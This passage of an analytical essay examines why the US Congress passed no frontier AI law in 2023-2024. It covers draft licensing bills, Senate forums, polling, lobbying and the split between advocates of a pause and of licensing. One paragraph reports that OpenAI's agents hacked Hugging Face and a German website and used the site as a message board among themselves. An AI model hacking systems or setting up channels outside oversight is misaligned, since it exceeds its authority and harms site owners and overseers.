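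The president could declare an AI emergency lasting up to a year, or longer if Congress consented. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or order a general moratorium. The agency could also act before the president did, but its powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Green-Lowe made this point in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* to correct Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of technology, who had written that the agency could act without the president for six months.

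Developers would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless, and could not argue in defense that the harm was unforeseeable or that the model was open source. Anyone who knowingly trained a model after the agency refused a permit could face at least ten years in prison.

### What close readers objected to

Chilson called the bill the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute thought it plainly unconstitutional, because developers would need the government's permission in advance. Both men were likely to oppose almost any licensing law, so their specific objections are more useful than the labels they gave the bill.

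Chilson's best point was that the bill would have limited Congress's power to cancel the AI agency's rules. Normally an agency can't reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form. The bill would have let the AI agency bring one back if it changed a single threshold or consequence by at least 20 percent. Members of Congress had little obvious reason to weaken their own oversight this way. Another clause would have made it hard for courts to strike down rules that tightened the definitions or permit criteria, but it gave no such protection to rules that loosened them.

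Another clause called for courts to amend any unconstitutional part of the law so that it still reduced security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, took this to mean that AI was too scary for the Constitution. That is unfair, since the clause kept courts within constitutional limits, but it did call for judges to rewrite laws, which they generally regard as Congress's job.

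Sympathetic readers had practical objections. An experienced political organizer found the draft professional but thought building a new agency was a serious mistake because an existing one could start sooner. Another reader estimated that at least 50 of the bill's provisions had no precedent in federal law, and argued that trying so many new things at once created too many ways to fail.

The bill also left some of the hardest decisions to the new agency. The agency would score companies on factors such as their safety plans and reputation, but the bill didn't set the score needed for a permit. A developer could spend heavily preparing to train a model without knowing what would satisfy the regulator, and officials could favor companies they liked. The bill's treatment of open models was also muddled. Nobody can monitor or switch off every copy of a model whose weights are public, so an open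 model would fail several of the deployment criteria, yet the bill forbade the agency to reject it automatically.

Some of these gaps were unavoidable. Congress often lets agencies settle technical details, and in 2024 nobody knew how to prove that a very capable model was safe. But the gaps also suggest that the lack of consensus Muehlhauser saw in 2021 persisted.

By July 2024 the Center for AI Policy had narrowed its immediate requests to cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections, noting that the election had left Congress little time (*CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan*, 2024).

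### From a framework to a Senate bill

A week after the model bill appeared, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a much narrower system in a letter to Schumer's working group (Office of Senator Reed, 2024). It would address only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It would cover only future models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order and a hundred times the lowest threshold in the model bill. Developers would need a license only to release a model, though they would have to notify the government before training it. The senators listed four options for who should run the system but had not chosen one.

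Romney and his colleagues took eight months to produce a bill. He said they had spent "the last several months" turning the framework into legislation, according to the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Moran mentioned feedback from industry and government.

The result was milder than the framework. A new office in the Commerce Department would have 90 days to review a model's safeguards before release, with a presumption that it would approve. The office would also develop a test that companies could run themselves. Large data centers would have to report their owners and locations, and companies that broke the rules would face penalties.

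Senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) on December 19, 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* described it as the first federal bill for robust oversight of frontier AI. That Congress had about two weeks left, Romney was retiring, and the bill died.

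Those eight months give a rough idea of how much time ready text could have saved. Some of that time must have gone into choosing an agency and working out the review, which advocates could have done beforehand. But the senators would have had to hear from industry and agree among themselves no matter who wrote the draft.

### Orphaned policies

In 2025 Green-Lowe argued that the movement still had the same problem. He listed eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody had worked out in detail and taken to the people who could adopt them.

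Thomas Larsen, who co-founded the Center for AI Policy, strongly favored mandatory insurance for AI developers, but the group never worked out how much coverage to require. Yonadav Shavit wrote a detailed paper in 2023 on how often inspectors would need to visit large computing clusters to monitor them, but nobody had settled who the inspectors would be, who would pay for the necessary hardware or what the penalties would be. In 2021, researchers proposed that the government promise not to bring antitrust cases against AI companies for agreeing on minimum safety standards. Four years later, Green-Lowe knew of no one who had drafted a letter making that promise for an official to sign.

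He thought fixing this would take fairly little work or money. A useful bill might be three pages long, textbooks on drafting cost about $50, and congressional lawyers would correct the formatting. A white paper could do nearly as well if its author decided the details. For example, the author could propose that the Energy Department hire three people to collect annual reports on where particular chips were, rather than suggest that the government might track advanced chips.

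Green-Lowe was asking donors to pay for more work like his own, so he had an interest in the conclusion. Some of his examples also have little to do with Congress, such as a treaty on autonomous weapons and a clause for company charters that would share out enormous AI profits. But his list is specific enough to check, and it supports the view that the movement often stopped working on an idea just before it became usable.

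### How much would text alone have done?

Critics are right that advocates missed an opportunity. A small team with a good lawyer could have written a short licensing bill by the summer of 2023. Staffers were asking for one in May and June, so the need was clear at the time. The movement spent far more on research than such a team would have cost.

It is much less clear that a bill would have become law. The modest bipartisan bills of 2023, such as those for a national commission and a biosecurity study, did not pass either. The Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* reported that Hawley was already complaining after Schumer's first forum that "nothing is advancing". Congress can also write long AI bills when it wants to. In June 2026, two House members released a 269-page draft, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

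Civil rights groups, by comparison, did have bill text. The ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) found that the AI Civil Rights Act, which senators introduced in 2024, closely resembled a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The Lawyers' Committee got its ideas into the Senate this way, which the Center for AI Policy did not manage with its own bill, but the AI Civil Rights Act also failed.

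If advocates had handed Blumenthal and Hawley a ten-page licensing bill in September 2023, the senators could plausibly have introduced a version by early 2024, most of a year before Romney's. Companies would have had to say which clauses they objected to, and bargaining could have started before the election took up Congress's attention. But a specific bill would also have given opponents something to attack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had praised the senators' framework, which was easy to do while it contained no threshold or penalties. Having a bill ready would probably have led to an earlier, better-informed debate and slightly raised the advocates' chance of winning it.

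Having bill text ready might have mattered more for a smaller measure. Lenhart noted that provisions creating task forces and reports usually pass inside larger packages. Those packages move on a deadline, so a member needs the wording at the right moment, and Senate drafters give amendments to bills already moving priority over new bills. Advocates could have offered a page or two of text to write Biden's reporting requirement into law. The Center for AI Policy did urge Congress to authorize the reporting rules explicitly, but only in October 2024, a month before the election.

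## Could Congress have passed a binding law in 2023 or 2024?

Even a well-drafted licensing law for frontier models had almost no chance in the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025. A narrower law, such as one requiring developers to report large training runs, would probably also have failed, but it had better odds because Congress could have attached it to a bill that had to pass anyway.

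### A narrowly divided Congress

The Senate had 49 Republicans, 48 Democrats and three independents who sat with the Democrats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 118th Congress* (2023). Schumer therefore needed at least nine Republicans to reach 60 votes. In March 2023 the House had 222 Republicans and 213 Democrats. If everyone voted, five Republicans could defeat a bill by joining the Democrats against it.

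Moderates from both parties could in theory have passed an AI bill together. But the speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor, and working with Democrats was dangerous for a Republican speaker. On October 3, 2023, a small group of hard-liners forced out Kevin McCarthy, days after he had used Democratic votes to avoid a government shutdown.

Republicans took three weeks to agree on a successor. Mascaro, Groves and colleagues (2023), in *GOP finally unites to elect Mike Johnson as House speaker*, described them as unable to conduct routine business in the meantime. Johnson, the party's fourth nominee, took over on October 25. He had until November 17 to pass a bill to keep the government funded, and Biden was asking for $105 billion for Ukraine, Israel and the border. That left the House very little time for AI just when the subject was getting the most attention. Biden signed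 his AI order five days after Johnson's election.

Congress enacted 34 laws in its 2023 session and 240 in the next, according to the National Archives' *118th Congress*. Legis1, which tracks legislation, ranks that total of 274 as the lowest in modern history. The previous Congress passed more than 350 bills, and the average since 1989 was above 380, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024).

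The total of 274 laws overstates how much this Congress did. Biden signed 65 of them in the first week of January 2025, and more than half of those named post offices. Laws have grown longer over the decades, so a count alone can mislead, but this Congress also enacted fewer pages of law than the previous one. By October 2024 it had enacted 2,705 pages, compared with 4,702 at the same point in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024).

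### Schumer's forums

The May 2023 hearing went about as well as supporters of regulation could have hoped. Blumenthal opened it by playing an imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, both favored a new agency. The third witness, IBM's Christina Montgomery, preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Blumenthal said Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake, though he warned that companies would easily outmaneuver an agency without enough money and expertise. However, the subcommittee had no licensing bill to vote on, and the Senate majority leader was planning a different approach.

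In June, Schumer presented his SAFE Innovation Framework, whose name stood for security, accountability, foundations, explainability and innovation. VentureBeat reported that he planned to hold "AI Insight Forums" instead of hearings, which he thought would not work for such a complicated subject. The *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, listed the time Congress would need to learn the subject among the main obstacles to a major law.

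Schumer and his three colleagues, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, held nine forums on six days between September 13 and December 6. More than 150 experts took part, according to the roadmap the group published afterward. The first forum brought together Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Leaders of unions and civil rights groups also attended, but some advocacy groups complained that executives dominated the guest list. The public could not watch. Axios (2023) reported that other senators could attend but not speak or ask questions.

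Safety advocates did take part in the forums. The eighth dealt with AI risks, and its 17 participants included Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two eminent AI researchers who had warned of extinction. Also present were people from OpenAI and Anthropic, and skeptics such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter, attended the forum on innovation, as did Tyler Cowen. Because the guests disagreed so much, the forums could establish only very general common ground. For example, everyone at the first forum agreed that government should both support innovation and set guardrails.

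Schumer called Biden's executive order a good start but said Congress still had to legislate, and Axios reported that the order had sped up work on Capitol Hill. But the working group did not publish its roadmap until May 15, 2024, a year after Altman's testimony and less than six months before the election. PolitiFact noted that presidential election years are notorious for little cooperation between the parties.

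### What the roadmap left out

The roadmap was most specific about money. It called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense, a figure from an earlier national commission, and endorsed a specific bill to give researchers access to computing power. It also supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and funding for the AI Safety Institute.

On catastrophic risk, the senators encouraged committees to "consider a resilient risk regime" based on what AI systems can do, and to work out when the government should require testing before a model's release. They also asked for a better definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, and for estimates of how likely and how dangerous it was. They urged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards.

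The roadmap did not propose licensing, a new regulator, mandatory testing or penalties, and it set no deadlines for committees. Miller and Hendrix (2024) found in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* that reactions outside industry were mostly unhappy, while IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap.

Safety advocates deserve little of the blame for this. Schumer chose the format and the timetable, and he could not have forced a stronger text on Republican colleagues who disagreed with it. Still, after a year of listening, the senators asked committees to answer the same questions that a bill's drafters would have asked in 2023.

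The House started later, in February 2024, when its leaders set up a task force of 24 members. The task force reported that December, when the Congress had only weeks left. Its report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The task force favored an incremental approach in which existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields. This approach left little room for a new agency to license frontier models, whose risks don't belong to any one field.

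### Many bills, few laws

Members of Congress proposed 171 AI-related bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), a chapter of its annual AI report. Only four passed in 2024. The count covers bills that contain the words "artificial intelligence", so many had little to do with regulating it, and it can miss AI provisions inside larger bills.

The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had enacted fewer than 30 AI bills between 2017 and May 2025, nearly half of them as parts of spending or defense laws. None of the AI bills created broad powers to regulate AI. The 118th Congress passed provisions on subjects such as AI for airport safety and equipment for detecting fentanyl.

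AI bills fared much like other bills in this Congress. Members introduced nearly 19,000 bills in all, and fewer than 1 percent had become law by mid-December 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive*. Members introduce many bills to make a point, without expecting them to pass.

### What voters wanted and how much they cared

Polls in 2023 found clear support for regulating AI. The table gives three, with their questions paraphrased. Reuters commissioned one from the polling company Ipsos. Organizations with an interest in AI risk paid for the other two: Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigned for regulation.

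| Sponsor and date | Sample | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Should a federal agency regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines? | 70% yes, 21% no |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 US adults | Does AI threaten humanity's future? | 61% yes, 22% no |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Do you support a federal agency to regulate AI? | 56% support, 14% oppose |

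Wording probably explains some of the gap between 70 and 56 percent, since comparing AI to medicine makes an agency sound normal. Wording also somewhat affected support for a pause. Rethink Priorities presented arguments on both sides and found 51 percent in favor, while the polling company YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent with other phrasings. But majorities held up across different questions and sponsors, which suggests that most Americans liked the idea of regulation.

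Americans did not care very much about the issue. In the same Rethink Priorities survey, about 72 percent of people worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. When Gallup asked Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, they named the government, inflation and immigration, and hardly anyone mentioned AI. A member of Congress who voted against an AI bill in 2024 had little reason to fear losing a seat over it. Poll questions also rarely mention what a policy would cost, and opponents of a real licensing bill would have made that their main argument.

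### Industry lobbying

Companies had started paying close attention. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles lobbying disclosures, counted 158 organizations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. Those that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on federal lobbying on all issues that year.

The $957 million covers all of those organizations' lobbying, including on taxes and health care. American lobbyists must disclose their total spending and the subjects they worked on, but not how much they spent on each subject. People sometimes wrongly quote the figure as the AI industry's budget for fighting regulation. Many of the organizations also wanted research money, government contracts or protection from AI.

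Specialized AI companies still spent relatively little on federal lobbying. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic went from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which released its models' weights and had more reason to fear licensing, spent about $19 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024 on lobbying across all subjects. These numbers probably understate the opposition a serious bill would have met, because no licensing bill was moving through Congress and companies had little to fight.

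### Privacy, children's safety and TikTok

People who think no AI law could have passed can point to technology bills that failed despite having more support, such as the 2022 online privacy bill. Americans had complained about online privacy for two decades, and companies, consumer groups and both parties said they wanted a national law. A House committee approved the bill 53 to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. California's representatives objected that it would override their state's stronger law, and the Democrat who led the relevant Senate committee thought its enforcement was too weak.

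In April 2024 that same Democrat, Maria Cantwell, agreed on a new draft with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee. House Republican leaders disliked it, and the committee canceled its June vote shortly before the meeting was due to start.

The Kids Online Safety Act got further. It would have required social media companies to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, and parents whose children had died after being bullied or exploited online campaigned for it in person. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass it together with a children's privacy bill, but the House never voted on it. Some Republicans worried about censorship, civil liberties groups opposed it, and large technology companies lobbied against it. Blumenthal had co-written that bill too. If he could not get a children's safety bill through the House after 91 senators had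 voted for it, he was unlikely to succeed with a licensing system that few voters had heard of.

The comparison with privacy law is imperfect. Privacy laws affect thousands of companies that make money from personal data, while a frontier AI law in 2023 would have applied to perhaps a dozen. Federal privacy bills also kept failing partly because states already had privacy laws to defend, and no state had a frontier AI law yet.

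The same Congress did impose one severe rule on a technology company. In March 2024, House members introduced a bill requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The House passed it eight days later, by 352 votes to 65, under a fast procedure requiring a two-thirds majority. Congress then put a revised version into a package with aid for Ukraine and Israel, and Biden signed it on April 24. The process took seven weeks, even though TikTok lobbied hard and its users called congressional offices in large numbers.

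So this Congress could act quickly when members of both parties saw a threat from China, intelligence officials backed them up in classified briefings, and another bill was about to pass. Frontier AI partly fit this pattern. Members worried about biological weapons and China, but concern about China worked against restricting American companies, since opponents could argue that regulation would let China catch up.

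### Was a narrow law possible?

There is a reasonable case that Congress could have passed a narrow law. By late 2023, Biden's executive order contained a detailed reporting rule. Putting it into a statute would have required no new agency and would have affected only a few companies, several of which had already made voluntary commitments on testing. The defense bill was an obvious place for it, since Congress passes one every year and both parties are used to adding unrelated provisions.

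The timing was bad, though. Both chambers had passed their versions of the 2023 defense bill in July, three months before Biden signed his order, and negotiators finished the combined text in early December. That gave advocates about five weeks to persuade the negotiators to add a provision that neither chamber had voted on, and any of the senior committee members involved could have blocked it. Advocates would have needed finished text in November and a powerful, committed sponsor. They might have done better to propose a reporting duty of their own design in the spring, before the bill reached the floor, but few people in Washington were asking for one yet.

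By the time of the next defense bill, the issue had become partisan. Some House Republicans complained in early 2024 that Biden had applied the Defense Production Act too broadly, and in July the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. Negotiators finished the bill in December, after Trump had won, so Republicans had little reason to write into law a rule he was about to cancel.

Advocates and companies tried to write the AI Safety Institute into law, and their attempt is the best test of how far a modest proposal could get. A Senate committee approved a bill to authorize the institute in July 2024, and a House committee approved a bill for a similar body in September. In October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, urged Congress to pass legislation before the end of the year. Congress didn't authorize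 the institute. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, was hostile to the idea, and a determined senator can do a lot to stop a bill when time is short.

Provisions in a large package can also be dropped before it becomes law. In December 2024 party leaders agreed on a government funding bill of more than 1,500 pages. It included a requirement that websites remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Musk and Trump attacked the package, and the deal collapsed. The version that became law ran to 51 pages in the official record and omitted the requirement, which Congress passed separately in 2025.

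The failed institute bill weakens both sides of the larger argument. Congress would not authorize even a voluntary testing body that the industry wanted, so critics cannot easily argue that it would have accepted licensing. Leicht's preferred strategy of building up such institutions also needed help from Congress that never came. The best remaining candidate for a binding law is a reporting duty attached to the 2023 defense bill. Trump could not have revoked it on his first day in office, though it would not have made any model safer by itself.

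### An illustrative calculation

Some made-up numbers help to show how much a missing bill could have mattered. Suppose a frontier AI law had to get through four steps. Somebody had to write usable text, leaders had to give it time on the floor, the Senate had to pass it, and the House had to pass it. Say the last three had chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, each assuming that the earlier steps had gone well. With little preparation, the chance of usable text was 0.3, and the chance of a law was:

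0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0054, or about 0.5 percent

If advocates had prepared properly and raised the first number to 0.9, the result would have been:

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0162, or about 1.6 percent

Having bill text ready triples the chance of a law here, but the law still fails more than 98% of the time. Critics are right that advocates neglected something that would have tripled their chances, but defenders are also right that advocates would almost certainly have lost anyway. The lack of a written bill is therefore not the reason the United States has no such law.

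Tripling the probability of any other step would have helped just as much. If Schumer had tripled the chance of floor time, from 0.2 to 0.6, the result would also have been 1.6 percent. But advocates could have supplied the text themselves with little effort, whereas they could not schedule a Senate vote. To people who feared extinction, even one extra percentage point was worth that effort.

Multiplying the odds of each step probably understates the chances, however, because the steps are not independent. Leaders are more likely to find time for a bill that is ready and they expect to pass. An alarming accident, or a president who cared about the issue, would have helped in both chambers.

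Suppose there was a one-in-five chance of a favorable political climate, in which the last three steps had chances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and that otherwise they had chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, but the chance of a law more than triples, because the same climate makes all three steps more likely. A provision in the defense bill could face most of its difficulty in one step. For example, negotiators might have a 0.1 chance of accepting it, and each chamber might then have a 0.95 chance of passing the whole package.

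| Illustrative assumption | Chance of a law when usable text has a 0.3 chance | When it has a 0.9 chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate bill, unrelated steps | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Separate bill, steps that tend to succeed together | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| Provision in the defense bill | 2.7% | 8.1% |

These numbers are assumptions rather than estimates, and the 0.1 for the negotiators could easily be too high. But preparation helps most when few other obstacles remain. On these assumptions, preparing text for the defense bill adds more than five percentage points, compared with about one for a separate bill whose steps are unrelated.

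## Did advocates weaken themselves by asking for different things?

Any law on frontier models has to settle whether companies may train larger ones, and on what terms. In 2023 safety advocates gave several incompatible answers. Some wanted a six-month halt, some wanted an indefinite one, and others would have let companies continue with a license or under their own safety policies. The disagreement probably slowed the drafting of a bill, but examples of officials who wanted to act and gave up because of it are much harder to find.

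### Calls for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public, verifiable six-month pause that included every major developer. If companies did not quickly agree to one, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The letter also proposed permanent measures, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing clusters, and liability for harm. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) stressed that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

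When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio had also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The total later passed 31,000. But a compulsory pause in the United States would almost certainly have needed an act of Congress, and the letter did not include a draft bill. The institute published its policy recommendations three weeks later.

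Andrew Ng objected that only governments could realistically stop every team, and that they would set a terrible precedent by halting a technology they did not understand. Many safety advocates worried more that careful companies might stop while careless ones caught up, and that chips would keep improving in the meantime.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little. In Time magazine that March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would track every advanced chip sold and lower the permitted computing power over the years. They would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data center by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war.

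Some of his allies thought this would drive away people who were just starting to worry about AI. Others replied that he was only being honest about what enforcing such a treaty could involve. The day after the article appeared, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about the article's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the briefing room laughed.

PauseAI, a campaign that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started that spring, took a position between the two. It wanted a treaty to stop the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 until developers could show such models were safe. Its protests in 2023 were small.

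### Licensing and Howard's reply

Altman's proposal in May was more moderate and easier to turn into law. He told senators that a new agency should license any project above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the license. The agency would set safety standards, such as tests for whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would check compliance. Licensing also appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework.

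The most thorough reply came in July 2023 from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no manufacturer can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. He concluded that a regulator could prevent misuse only by denying the public access to the model itself and limiting them to a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

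People inside a few licensed companies would still have the full model. If AI became as powerful as safety advocates expected, Howard thought, these companies could become stronger than any state. Everyone else who wanted power would try to steal the models, or spend about $100 million training their own. New competitors would need permission from a licensing board, which the established companies would have a strong incentive to capture. He noted that *Frontier AI Regulation* had many authors with connections to OpenAI and Google.

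Howard preferred rules on dangerous uses of AI, mandatory disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and openly available models that many people could study and use for defense.

Howard's warning about concentrated power is hard to dismiss, since licensing protects companies that already have licenses. A law could reduce this problem through strict conflict-of-interest rules or research access for outsiders, but could not remove it. His claim that governments would end up policing personal computers is less convincing. He pointed out that volunteers could pool their gaming hardware to train models, but the leading developers have kept using large, expensive data centers, which are much easier to find.

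He also thought that developing a model could not itself be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But developers use their own models too. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and a German website, which they turned into a message board for each other. Rules that apply only when a customer uses a model for something risky would do little to address such incidents.

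Other advocates hoped to start with responsible scaling policies and later make them compulsory. Anthropic backed this approach, as did Paul Christiano, whose research group had helped develop the idea. Christiano said the policies were no substitute for regulation. Miotti and Wasil raised the strongest objection, which concerned the burden of proof.

| Demand | Could a company train a model more powerful than GPT-4? | What governments would have had to do |
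| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute's pause | Not for at least six months | Impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to stop |
| PauseAI's treaty | Not until developers could show that it was safe | Negotiate the treaty and enforce it at home |
| Yudkowsky's ban | No, with no end date | Limit computing power worldwide, by force if necessary |
| Licensing | Yes, with approval | Create a regulator and decide which models need a license |
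| Compulsory scaling policies | Yes, unless tests found dangers that its safeguards could not handle | Write the tests and safeguards into law and check compliance |

The groups were less divided than they appear in the table, because some supported more than one demand. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had led the call for a pause, joined the youth group Encode Justice in an open letter in favor of AI licensing.

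### The debate of September 2023

Before ChatGPT, most of the movement had not asked governments to slow AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said in 2022 that the question readers of his AI safety posts asked most often was why not. Part of his answer was that safety researchers and AI developers belonged to the same community, as if environmentalists and oil executives all went to the same parties. If the researchers started a fight with the companies, they could lose whatever influence they had there.

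In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organized a debate on pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would probably backfire. She said researchers learn how to make models safe by working with powerful ones, so a pause would push them back toward theory. Development would also move to countries with fewer scruples. And once the pause ended, companies could use several years of chip improvements at once, which would make progress more sudden.

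Another participant feared that a pause might never end, and estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Holly Elmore, who later led PauseAI's American branch, wanted advocates to take the case for a pause to the public. David Manheim, a policy researcher, saw a moratorium as something governments would build up through negotiation, not impose all at once. Some preferred to pause later, when models were close to dangerous and a few months of extra safety research would be most valuable.

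Everyone involved took the danger seriously, but in his summary, *Pause for Thought*, Alexander found that they could not agree on what a pause meant, whether it was feasible or whether it would help. They came closer to agreement on how a pause would have to work. Governments would ban training above a computing threshold around GPT-4's level and either leave smaller models alone or have a regulator oversee them. They would enforce the ban at home by tracking advanced chips, and abroad by refusing to sell chips to countries that did not join.

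A licensing system needs most of the same regulatory tools as a pause. Supporters of each could have asked Congress for the same first law, one that made developers report large training runs and let the government track large computing clusters. The pause letter had already asked for the tracking. This law would not have committed anyone to either policy, so advocates could have written it without settling their argument about pausing.

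### Agreement on 22 words

The extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, by contrast left out everything that people might dispute. Its stated purpose was to open up discussion and to show experts who took severe risks seriously how many others did too, and by May a single sentence was enough to do that.

Altman had criticized the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". An article in Fortune pointed out that the new statement had hardly any nuance but dropped the pause, and that Altman now headed the list of signers. People who wanted to ban large training runs and people who were about to start one could both sign it.

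The statement could not include a specific policy without losing signatories. A call for licensing would have put off people who feared concentrated power, and a call for a pause would have put off the company heads. A government could therefore agree that reducing the risk of extinction was "a global priority" and respond with a treaty, a research grant or a conference.

The statement didn't win over everyone, either. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published the same day, argued that the greatest dangers of a technology usually come from the people who control it. It also noted that the idea of extinction risk had already reached government, since the British prime minister's office had invoked it and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. The statement usefully helped make a fringe worry respectable, but advocates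 still had to follow it with a request, and they did not have a common one.

### Did officials hear conflicting advice?

They did, and the May hearing is a good example. Gary Marcus had signed the pause letter and Altman had not. Blumenthal opposed a moratorium because America's adversaries would keep going. He still supported the weaker demand for safeguards, which both Altman and Marcus could accept, and four months later he and Hawley proposed licensing. Hearing about a pause had evidently not put him off regulation.

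That autumn, campaigners for a full halt complained that people kept telling them that they were a minority even within the safety community and that there was an acceptable way to keep building larger models. They believed that many colleagues privately wanted a halt but publicly praised scaling policies because a halt seemed unrealistic. If that is true, politicians got a misleading idea of what experts thought, but the campaigners did not show that this changed any government's decision.

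Officials also heard from people who thought the danger was exaggerated. Schumer's forum on AI risks included Bengio and Ng, who would still have disagreed about the danger even if every safety group had endorsed the same bill. Agreement doesn't guarantee success in Congress either. Supporters of a national privacy law agreed that one was needed and still failed to get it passed.

The clearest damage happened earlier, when groups within the movement that disagreed about the goal were slow to write anything down, even though none of them needed the others' permission to draft a bill.

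### Could the extreme demands have helped?

The sociologist Herbert Haines used the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radicals affect its moderates. He found that outside donations to moderate civil rights organizations grew as Black activism became more militant in the 1960s. By analogy, Yudkowsky's talk of airstrikes might have made a licensing agency seem moderate.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, always described in the same way, and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, and whether it had a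 radical agenda. Radical tactics by the other group increased support for the moderates, who seemed less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a group that wants to end new oil and gas projects, blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 percent, and it tended to rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group of people who missed the protests, so something else might explain part of the change.

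These studies are less reassuring for pause campaigners than they first appear. In 2023 the campaigners combined radical demands with mild tactics such as letters, articles and small legal protests, but in the experiments the tactics mattered, not the demands. The main groups also avoid the kind of action that had the effect. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI US insists on nonviolence and obeying the law and does not work with Stop AI, a more confrontational group. Control AI doesn't organize demonstrations, although it flew a blimp over the 2023 summit.

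About half of Americans supported a pause in polls. The idea was extreme mainly in Washington, and the experiments did not include senators. The pause letter may still have helped licensing by making it the moderate option when Altman testified eight weeks later. Blumenthal's reaction is consistent with this, but he might have supported licensing anyway.

### The same dispute in 2026

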